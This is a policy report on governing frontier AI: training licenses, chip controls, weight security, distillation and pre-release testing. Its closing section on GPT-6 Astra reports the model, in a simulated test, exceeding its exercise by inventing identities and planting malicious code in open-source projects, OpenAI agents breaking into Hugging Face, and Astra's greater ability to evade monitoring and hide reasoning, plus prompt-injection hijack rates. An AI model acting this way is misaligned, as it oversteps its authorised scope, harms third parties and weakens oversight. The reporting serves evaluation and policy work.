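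A license could also protect the largest companies from competition. Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can increase the power of incumbents, and propose subsidies to help smaller developers comply. The paperwork may matter little to a company that can afford a frontier run, but delay could matter more. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million at 2024 prices. At that rate, the 29-day run on 100,000 chips costs $2.4 million a day, and keeping those chips idle for a 60-day review would cost about $145 million, twice as much as the training. A large company can use the chips for other work in the meantime, but a start-up with a single model cannot. A short deadline for decisions would therefore help small companies more than a subsidy for paperwork.

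Regulators may also come to favor the companies they oversee, especially if they rely on those companies for expertise. Anderljung and colleagues suggest waiting periods before officials can take jobs in the industry, staff rotation, and independent advice. These standard precautions work only if the government can hire people who understand frontier models.

The remaining objection is that foreign rivals would keep training. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Even Scher and colleagues, who want training to stop, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. No agreement binds the two countries. According to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, their leaders met in Washington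 in September 2026 and then announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue on AI for November, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

This is a strong argument against a long unilateral pause. It is weaker against a license that takes a few weeks and mostly requires good security, because a country loses more of its lead when a rival steals a model than when an office reviews one. Casar instead replied that no other industry is allowed to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. This supports binding rules, but it does not show that they should apply to training.

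### How a state would find an unlicensed run

A license or a cap has little effect if developers can secretly ignore it. Governments have a good chance of detecting the largest training runs, because these need thousands of expensive, specialized chips from a few suppliers. Scher and colleagues propose to locate existing chips by combining sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence work, measurements of power use, inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Manufacturers would then report new chips as they made them.

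How well this works depends on the size of the run. The table shows what a developer would need to finish a run in 90 days, assuming each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling.

| Size of the run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.45 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |

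A power company would know about a new customer that needed 45 megawatts, but the smallest run in the table uses only about as much electricity as a large commercial building. To enforce a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a government would therefore have to keep track of the chips. For this reason the draft treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside monitored facilities. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. On the table's assumptions, they would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only 18 days to reach 10^22. The limit would prevent most secret runs above the cap, but developers could still secretly carry out smaller runs that legally need approval.

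Finding a data center does not reveal what its chips are doing. A company that legitimately uses chips to answer customers' questions could use some of them to train a new model. Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuous physical access. Later, they would replace some inspections by fitting the chips with tamper-resistant devices that distinguish training from ordinary use. They acknowledge that such close monitoring could leak sensitive information.

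When a developer rents chips, the cloud company has a record of how many it used and for how long. From this the company can work out the most compute the developer could have used, even if it never looks at the developer's data. Biden's 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those who trained large models. A customer could try to avoid notice by splitting a training run among several cloud companies, although moving data between distant sites would slow the training. Regulators would have to compare the companies' records to detect this.

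### Control over chips as indirect permission

The United States already decides, to some extent, who can train large models abroad, because it controls exports of the best chips. It allows Nvidia's H200 into China case by case (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), so a Chinese developer that wants to train on H200s legally may depend on US approval. But approving a sale is not a judgment about any of the models the buyer trains, and the buyer can use the chips for years to train any number of them. Controls on shipments also don't by themselves cover a developer that rents chips in a third country.

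Smuggling weakens the system further. Jensen Huang, a co-founder of Nvidia, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He said that Nvidia itself had complied with export controls (Newsweek, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The Commerce Department had already issued a rule in mid-November to close a loophole in the chip controls, its first policy response to a scandal involving Huang (Dille, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, 2026).

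In July Congress moved to add three measures that would tighten export controls, including the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, to the annual defense bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the first time on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one needed to add the measures to the bill. The measures were not yet law on 5 December.

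The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling Blackwell-class chips, one generation ahead of the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. This would probably make large training runs slower and more expensive for Chinese developers, but it would not prevent them, since developers could still use older imports, Chinese chips and smuggled chips.

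The Chip Security Act is more useful for detection. Within a year of its passage, the Commerce Department would have to require some way of checking whether exported chips have been diverted. The department could choose among several methods, such as signals that verify a chip's location or periodic visits to the buyer. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, examines the version that a House committee passed in March. He objects that a buyer who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence, and that a year is too long to wait. The first objection is sound if the department relies on visits alone, but the department could meet it by making the visits unannounced.

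Another of Sanders' bills, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would limit training inside the United States by the same indirect means. It would halt the construction of new data centers until Congress passed laws to protect the public from the dangers of AI. This would slow the growth of training capacity, but owners of existing data centers could still train whatever they chose. It would also stop the construction of data centers that only run finished models. To enforce a domestic training license, the government would need a register of the chips in American data centers. The Chip Security Act would not provide one because it covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries.

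## Who may receive a model's weights?

The developer of a frontier model mostly decides who gets a copy of the weights. In January 2025 the United States adopted a rule that required a license to export some models' weights, but it never enforced the rule and repealed it in November 2026. EU and California law require developers to guard weights against theft, but neither lists people or companies that may not receive them.

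### What a recipient can do

A developer can cut off a customer who has remote access, but someone who holds the weights can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model unobserved. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, found that to run the model, such a person needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers. The computing power then cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, while training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the weights themselves may reveal it.

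A contract that forbids copying a model's weights cannot undo a leak. RAND cites two leaks of leading models, and both began with people who had permission to use the models. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online. In early 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model.

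### From the developer's staff to the public

Suppose again that a company has just trained Heron, and that some of the engineers who need to work on it are foreign citizens. The government must decide whether their nationality matters. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a license before giving foreign persons, including its own employees, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Rozenshtein warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that a control on weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government. Two weeks after the order, the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

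An employee of any nationality can steal a model's weights, so limiting access by job may help more than limiting it by nationality. RAND points out that most work with a model does not require free access to the full weights. A company can give engineers an interface that lets them run the model but not copy the weights.

A cloud host needs the weights on servers it owns or houses. The developer depends on the host's security and staff as well as its own, and every additional host gives thieves another place to try to steal the weights. Regulators have to decide whether the host must meet the same security standard as the developer.

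Government testers can measure many of a model's abilities through remote access, especially if the developer turns off its filters for them. They need further access to find out what a hostile user could do by fine-tuning the model, but the developer could let them fine-tune it on the developer's own servers. A government that held several companies' weights would also become an attractive target for spies. Governments should therefore have to explain which tests they cannot do remotely before they ask for a copy of the weights.

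Allied governments may want weights because a country that relies on remote access to an American model can lose that access overnight, as foreign users of Fable 5 did in June. It is unclear whether American companies may share their newest models with other governments at all. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists this among the questions left unsettled because the Trump administration had not published its framework for reviewing frontier models.

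A developer may also want to keep weights in its own or a rented data center abroad, to serve customers there better. The weights then leave the country even though no new company receives them. The Commerce Department's newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers the chips in foreign data centers. It requires a license if a center will supply a large amount of computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, which could do 10^24 operations in about 38 days at the speed assumed earlier. The rule makes it harder to run a stolen or downloaded model on a large scale, but it sets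 no conditions for storing American weights abroad.

Finally, a developer can release the weights to the public, which gives them to everyone in the other groups and to anyone the developer would have turned away.

### How export law treats weights

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules on exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The regulations define an export to include sending an item out of the United States "in any manner" (*15 C.F.R. § 734.13*), so transferring a file abroad is an export, just as shipping goods is.

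Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a deemed export. The law treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. If weights are controlled technology, a company that gives a copy to a Brazilian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco has exported them to Brazil. It would not be an export if the engineer were a permanent resident of the United States, because the deemed export regulations do not apply to permanent residents or naturalized citizens, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*.

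The definition leaves out object code, the form of a program that computers run and people can hardly read. Legal writers have mostly taken the view that weights are not like object code, though a company might argue that they are, since people cannot read weights either. Rozenshtein calls weights "the actual technology item itself", and Harvard Law Review, citing him, concludes that giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology. Whether a person who only uses a model remotely also receives an export is a separate dispute, which the Fable 5 order made urgent.

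The regulations can cover an item without requiring a license for it. The need for a license depends mainly on whether the item is on the Commerce Control List, where it is going and who will use it. Technology and software that a company has already published generally fall outside the regulations.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration added model weights to the export control list in its last week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created a new entry, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The bureau reasoned that a thief could copy weights and send them anywhere in the world instantly. It also wanted time to study the risks of each generation of models before their weights spread.

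The entry covered the weights of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A company needed a license to send such weights to any country, and the bureau would presume it should refuse every application, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The rule also covered some closed models that developers trained abroad with chips based on American technology.

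Under a large exception to this requirement, companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could export weights without a license, except to countries under arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The bureau listed 18 low-risk places besides the United States, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. It also planned to set security conditions for weights stored abroad, but it added no restrictions on remote access.

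The bureau exempted open weights from the license requirement, citing a 2024 report in which NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, advised the government to monitor the risks of open models but not yet restrict them. As a result, a company would have needed a license to give a copy of its weights to one customer in China, and would almost certainly have been refused one, but it could have published the same weights for everyone in China to download.

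The rule also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open ones, even if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. This makes sense, since there is little point in guarding an ability that anyone can download. But the exemption also allowed foreign companies to loosen an American control. If a Chinese developer published the weights of a model more powerful than an American company's closed one, the American weights would no longer need a license.

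Published accounts disagree about when the rule ended. Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office, while Harvard Law Review dates the rescission to May 2025. In June 2026, Mayer Brown describes the rule as one the administration had decided not to enforce, and the official documents show that this account is right.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department issued a press release telling its staff not to enforce the rule. The department said in one version that it had "announced" a rescission and in another that it had "initiated" one. An agency cannot normally repeal a regulation by press release. In May 2026 GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The department had told GAO that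 the rescission was unfinished. It had sent a final rule on the subject for White House review in February but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

The formal rescission came on 19 November 2026, in the rule on foreign data centers. According to Morrison Foerster, that rule removed entry 4E091 and most of the other provisions. So for about 18 months, the license requirement for weights was law but the government did not apply it. During that time, the law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the requirement, partly because the government has five years to bring a case.

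The entry for weights still existed in June 2026, although Harvard Law Review said that it did not and that the Commerce Department therefore could not use it against Anthropic. To use it, the department would have had to break its promise not to enforce the entry. It would also have gained control over only the weights, when its aim was to stop people from using the models.

The control list currently has no entry for weights. The department can still send one company an is-informed letter, which tells it that a particular export now needs a license, as it did with Anthropic. This is fast, but other developers learn little about which of their own models might need a license. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead publish technical criteria under 0Y521, a temporary category for items it has not yet classified. Developers could then check their models in advance.

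### Five levels of security

Rules about who may receive weights do not prevent theft. RAND therefore proposed five security levels, based on interviews with 32 experts. Each level corresponds to a stronger attacker than the one before. The last column gives RAND's rough estimate of what that attacker could spend on a single operation.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget |
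|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in routine operations | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority | $1 billion |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the security company Irregular, summarizes a study that the company's chief executive co-wrote. According to the summary, the study identifies 38 kinds of attack. Some depend on software flaws, and others on bribing or threatening employees. A company that encrypts its weights perfectly but lets hundreds of people copy them would still be an easy target.

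The weights of frontier models take up terabytes, and their size can make them harder to steal. A thief could copy a two-terabyte file over a connection of 10 gigabits a second in less than half an hour. If the company limits all traffic out of the building to 10 megabits a second, the same theft takes more than 18 days, which gives the security team a much better chance of noticing it. The limit hardly affects customers, because text answers are small. But it works only if the weights stay in a few well-guarded places, and *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, reports that researchers sometimes still keep them on laptops.

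Developers seldom say plainly which RAND level they meet. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had activated its own "ASL-3" security standard, with more than 100 controls, including limits on outgoing data. It designed the standard to stop criminal groups and most insiders but not the most sophisticated state attackers, which makes it close to RAND's level 3. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale directly and recommends higher levels for more dangerous abilities. Because these are only recommendations, an outsider cannot tell from them how secure the company's data centers are.

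Level 5 is still a goal. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, a co-author of the RAND study, proposes a national effort to reach it. The first version of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026. Meanwhile, the developers with the most valuable weights are the most likely to attract the attackers in the bottom two rows of the table.

EU law requires less security than RAND recommends. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice adds some detail by requiring companies that sign it to state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outside groups that do not work for a state. Like the Diffusion Rule, the code exempts models less capable than one the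 public can already download. The duty also ends when the company publishes the weights.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe in their published safety plans how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer or modification. New York's amended RAISE Act takes the same approach. California also requires companies to follow their plans, so a developer that promises little security can comply more easily than one that promises a lot. A required minimum level of security would close this gap, and lawmakers could use RAND's existing scale to define it.

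### Access without the weights: Project Glasswing

A developer can let others use a powerful model without giving them the weights. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking abilities, but offered it to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. The partners used the model remotely, so Anthropic could watch for misuse and end a partner's access.

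Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. This is stronger evidence for Anthropic's caution than for the benefit to the partners, because attackers need working exploits, while defenders mostly need to find and repair flaws. A working exploit does help defenders decide what to repair first.

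The head start was short. On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The Commerce Department issued its order three days later. On 26 June it relaxed the order for Mythos 5, allowing the model to go to what Anthropic described as "U.S. organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure". Mayer Brown reports that on the same day another developer, having shown the government what its new models could do, released them first to a small group of trusted partners.

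In programs like these, someone has to choose the partners. A small hospital or a foreign power company may need help as much as a large American bank but is less likely to be chosen. A fair program would publish its criteria and let organizations apply. Even an unfair one has an important advantage over handing out weights, because the developer can add partners later and remove those that misuse the model.

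### Should developers publish frontier weights?

The strongest open-weight models now come mostly from China. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. It also cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that leading open models are only four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability.

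Both sides of the debate can use that estimate. Attackers gain little when a company publishes a model that is no better at hacking than the best open one, since they already have a substitute, but publishing the best model in the world would give them its abilities four to seven months sooner. By the same estimate, attackers could have expected an open model as good as Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, whatever Anthropic did.

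Software companies can use a few months to find and repair flaws, and Project Glasswing was an attempt to help them do so. But many organizations install repairs late, and some old equipment never gets them. Biological weapons are a harder case because software updates can't protect people from a new disease. The institute's estimate covers only hacking, so it isn't evidence that publishing a model with dangerous biological abilities would add little risk.

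Supporters of publication have a strong case on research. People outside a company can study a model's internal workings only if they have the weights, and much of what is known about how easily safeguards can be removed comes from experiments with open models. Supporters also point to privacy and reliability, since a bank can search its own code for flaws without sending the code to anyone, and it can keep using a downloaded model whatever happens to the developer. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for every customer within hours of the government's order. Customers with a copy of an open model had no such problem, but a shutdown would not stop an attacker with a copy either.

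The third argument is about competition. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open weights and proposes a safe harbor (a form of legal protection) for American developers who publish their weights. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American strategy of relying on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Hedlin thinks the United States should make safer open models a national priority, or it will leave the market for open models to China.

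These are good reasons to publish American models that can compete with the best Chinese open ones, but weaker reasons to publish the most capable American model, because a developer can win over users of Qwen or Kimi with a model that is only a little better. Publishing a model near that level also adds the least risk. A sensible policy would let developers publish models close to the best open ones with few formalities, and ask for much stronger evidence before they publish a model with a dangerous ability that no open model has.

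The American government has so far been more lenient than this. Its framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models was to exempt open ones, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told the industry in August they were considering whether to include them. The EU applies its most serious duties to models with systemic risk even if the developer publishes the weights.

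### Getting the abilities without the weights

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, gives a company some of the benefit of a rival's weights without access to them. Securing the weights does not prevent this, because the company can collect the answers through the rival's ordinary paid service.

Copying a model by training another on its answers can be cheap. In 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly from its large R1 model, to teach smaller models to reason. Buying that many answers from an American company, at 5,000 tokens each and $10 per million tokens, would cost a rival $40,000. The copy would probably be worse than the original, particularly on subjects the questions did not cover, but the rival could publish the copy's weights.

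On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique during talks in July. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

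The answer matters for the debate about open weights. If the American official is right, the gap is four to seven months partly because American companies sell access so freely, and it would widen if they stopped the copying. If the other two are right, stricter limits on access would inconvenience customers but slow Chinese developers only a little. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the question.

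American developers can make distillation harder by checking who their customers are, looking for accounts that send suspiciously systematic questions, and hiding a model's intermediate reasoning, which is especially useful for training. A determined company can respond by spreading its questions over thousands of accounts in other people's names. Some of these defenses also hurt honest customers, who may want to see the reasoning to check an answer.

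A rival can also learn how a model was made. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the five-level approach to the methods and know-how behind AI systems, and identifies 44 ways others might obtain them. Some of this know-how can be explained in a short conversation, so a limit on outgoing data cannot protect it the way it protects a file of several terabytes. An employee who moves to another company can take it along without copying anything.

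## Must a model be tested before release, and can the tester say no?

Developers of frontier models test them before release and often invite outsiders to test them too. No US federal or British law requires developers to allow outside testing, and no outside tester in either country has the legal power to stop a release. The EU requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, and the European Commission can intervene over a serious danger, but developers do not need its approval to release a model. In practice, American officials have already gone further than the law provides. In June 2026 they decided which customers could be first to use a new OpenAI model, three weeks after President Trump signed an order that describes such reviews as voluntary.

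### Four questions about testing

People who call for mandatory testing can mean different things. A regime can be strict about one part of testing and lax about the rest, so it helps to ask separately whether the rules require an outside test, who carries it out, what access and time the tester gets, and what happens after a bad result.

| Regime | Outside test compulsory? | Who tests | Access and time | After a bad result |
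|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own policy | No | OpenAI and outsiders it invites | OpenAI decides | OpenAI's leadership decides |
| Agreements with the US and UK institutes | No | Government scientists | The two sides negotiate | The developer decides |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | The developer and independent evaluators | "Adequate" | The developer decides, but the Commission can intervene |
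| US order of June 2026 | No | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days | The order does not say |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Yes | A federal program | Code and weights on request | No automatic ban |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework policy sets High and Critical levels of dangerous ability and requires stronger safeguards at each. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on testing that model, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides whether the safeguards are good enough for a launch. So a bad test result under this policy normally leads to more safeguards and only sometimes to a delay.

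The government institutes are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department. In August 2024 the US institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe the UK institute's role as more institutionalized than the new US framework, although it too is voluntary for now. Both institutes can report their findings to a developer, but neither can delay a release.

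In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by attacking them as a hostile user would. It does not require outside evaluators, but the Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to use qualified independent evaluators alongside their own staff. Companies are exempt if the new model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The second exception is reasonable while there are few good evaluators, but it weakens the requirement most where outside expertise is scarcest. The developer then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote beforehand, and explains its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office.

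The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go furthest on access. It would create an evaluation program in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part and hand over materials on request, which could include code, training data and weights. They could not deploy an advanced system until they had complied. But the bill as introduced sets no standard that a system must meet to be released. A developer that cooperated fully and got a terrible result could apparently still release the model, unless Congress later adopted the permanent oversight system that the bill requires the department to propose.

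### The order of June 2026

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary framework for developers and a classified process for benchmarking how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the benchmark results to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will use it first.

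The 30-day review comes before release to the trusted partners, not before public release as news reports often say, so the public may wait much longer. Hospitals and banks that need the model to find flaws in their own software would also wait, unless officials gave them access during the review. The order sets no minimum period, so a developer that offered access for two days could apparently still say it had taken part. It does not specify whether testers may fine-tune the model or switch off its filters. The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not meet it.

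The 30 days were a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had publicly compared their plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new drugs in the United States. Both the draft and the final order reject that model and rule out any compulsory license, preclearance or permit. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the final order "voluntary in form" but points to the institutions it builds, including the NSA's benchmarks and a government-managed review period.

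The agencies finished the framework on time but kept it secret. On 3 August an official confirmed that it was final and gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. On 4 August representatives of more than ten companies met officials to go through it. Some attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details, and the White House had not put any one department in charge, according to Gao (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

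In September more than 25 organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that keeping it secret helps the largest laboratories, because officials had previewed it to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers (Stan, 2026, *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and the White House does not appear to have released it since.

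Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and attackers could learn from them which abilities worry the NSA. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish how long a review takes, what access it needs, how it chooses partners and how a company can contest a decision.

At the end of September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) made a further promise at the White House, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It calls for independent audits, controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior, and a committee of each company's board to review progress. No one announced any means of enforcing it, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.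 An auditor under this commitment could criticize a company but could not stop it from releasing a model.

### What "voluntary" meant for GPT-5.6

Washenko (2026) reported in *OpenAI Will Initially Only Release ChatGPT 5.6 To Government-Approved Customers* that on 25 June OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6, at first only to customers the government had approved. The report used the subheading "So much for voluntary review." Gao adds that OpenAI limited the release at the government's request and that officials approved access case by case.

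The framework did not exist yet, since the agencies had until 1 August to design it. The order envisages developers and officials choosing trusted partners together, which is close to what happened. But it gives officials no power to choose a company's customers if the company objects.

Two weeks earlier, the government had used a different power to issue its order on Anthropic's Fable 5. OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing might bring a similar order. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology whom Gao cites, calls the arrangement soft compliance. In her view, a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

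Companies that the government never threatens also face milder pressures to take part. Levi and colleagues expect no penalties for companies that stay out of the framework, but warn that they may be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts, federal cybersecurity resources or a place among the trusted partners. TechTarget notes that taking part may become an unofficial requirement for businesses that work with federal agencies.

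"Voluntary" therefore meant that no law required OpenAI to submit GPT-5.6 for approval, although refusing could have seriously hurt the company. The government got a restriction quickly, and OpenAI kept its model on the market without a formal order against it. Customers who wanted early access lost out. If officials turned a company down, it had no published criteria to cite and no known way to appeal. Gao reports that five Democratic senators later asked the White House to explain its standards for assessing models, and wrote that Americans and AI companies need clear rules instead of shifting ad hoc instructions.

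A compulsory test with public rules might have left OpenAI freer than this voluntary one did. The company would at least have known what officials could ask for and when they had to finish testing.

### How outsiders tested GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In one internal test, Astra worked for 29 hours to break into a browser, and for another 12 to adapt its attack to the official version. OpenAI's policy called for stronger safeguards in response to this result, and the company added them and went ahead with the release. Some organizations got access on the first day and paying users over the following days, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

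The outside testers received very different kinds of access, as the system card describes.

| Tester | Access | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Included the model's raw reasoning; limited time | Attacks on outside targets in simulations; more ability to evade monitoring |
| Apollo Research | Three days, two of them with high-volume access and visible reasoning | Little deception, but frequent awareness of the test |
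| SecureBio | Versions with and without safeguards | Refused 82.9% of harmful biology requests, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Irregular | Isolated test environments | Solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, up from 34 |
| Gray Swan | Version with safeguards | Hidden instructions hijacked it in 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27% |
| Four private red teams | Interface that showed which safeguard had blocked them | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

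The most useful outside result came from AISI. Its testers gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes went beyond the exercise and attacked the makers of open-source software, for example by inventing identities and contributing malicious code. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled out using it. Nothing real was harmed, because other AI models simulated every system Astra touched.

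OpenAI had built a test of a similar weakness after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. In that test, Astra never tried to attack the planted targets, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 55.4 percent of cases. AISI, an outsider with a different idea of what might go wrong, found a failure that OpenAI's test had not. Without AISI's result, a reader would have thought the problem solved. The two tests differ in many ways, so AISI's result does not prove OpenAI's wrong, but it does show why a second tester is worth having.

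AISI also found that, without writing down any reasoning, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could solve only those that take people under 4 minutes. Developers rely partly on reading a model's reasoning to catch misbehavior, so a model that needs to write down less of it is harder to monitor. OpenAI reports that AISI could not complete its tests of how this works when Astra acts as an agent, and that limited time reduced the depth of AISI's analysis.

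The card describes no outside finding that delayed the launch or changed its terms. OpenAI says that it fixed additional jailbreaks found by its own automated searches, and that it has a rapid process for fixing those that outsiders report. AISI was still running follow-up experiments on the open-source attacks when the card came out, so OpenAI launched the model before AISI knew how serious its finding was.

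The card's sections on Astra, the most capable hacking model OpenAI had released, name no US government tester. The government may still have tested the model in a classified review that left no public trace, so the public cannot tell whether the June order had any effect on it.

### When OpenAI told itself no

The clearest refusals in 2026 came from inside OpenAI. On 9 August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Halts New Model Rollout Due to Security Worries* (2026) reported that the company was pausing internal activity related to Astra because of security concerns. OpenAI later described a narrower pause, covering only the work that did not yet meet its new safeguards. The interruption was short, and the launch came 25 days after the report.

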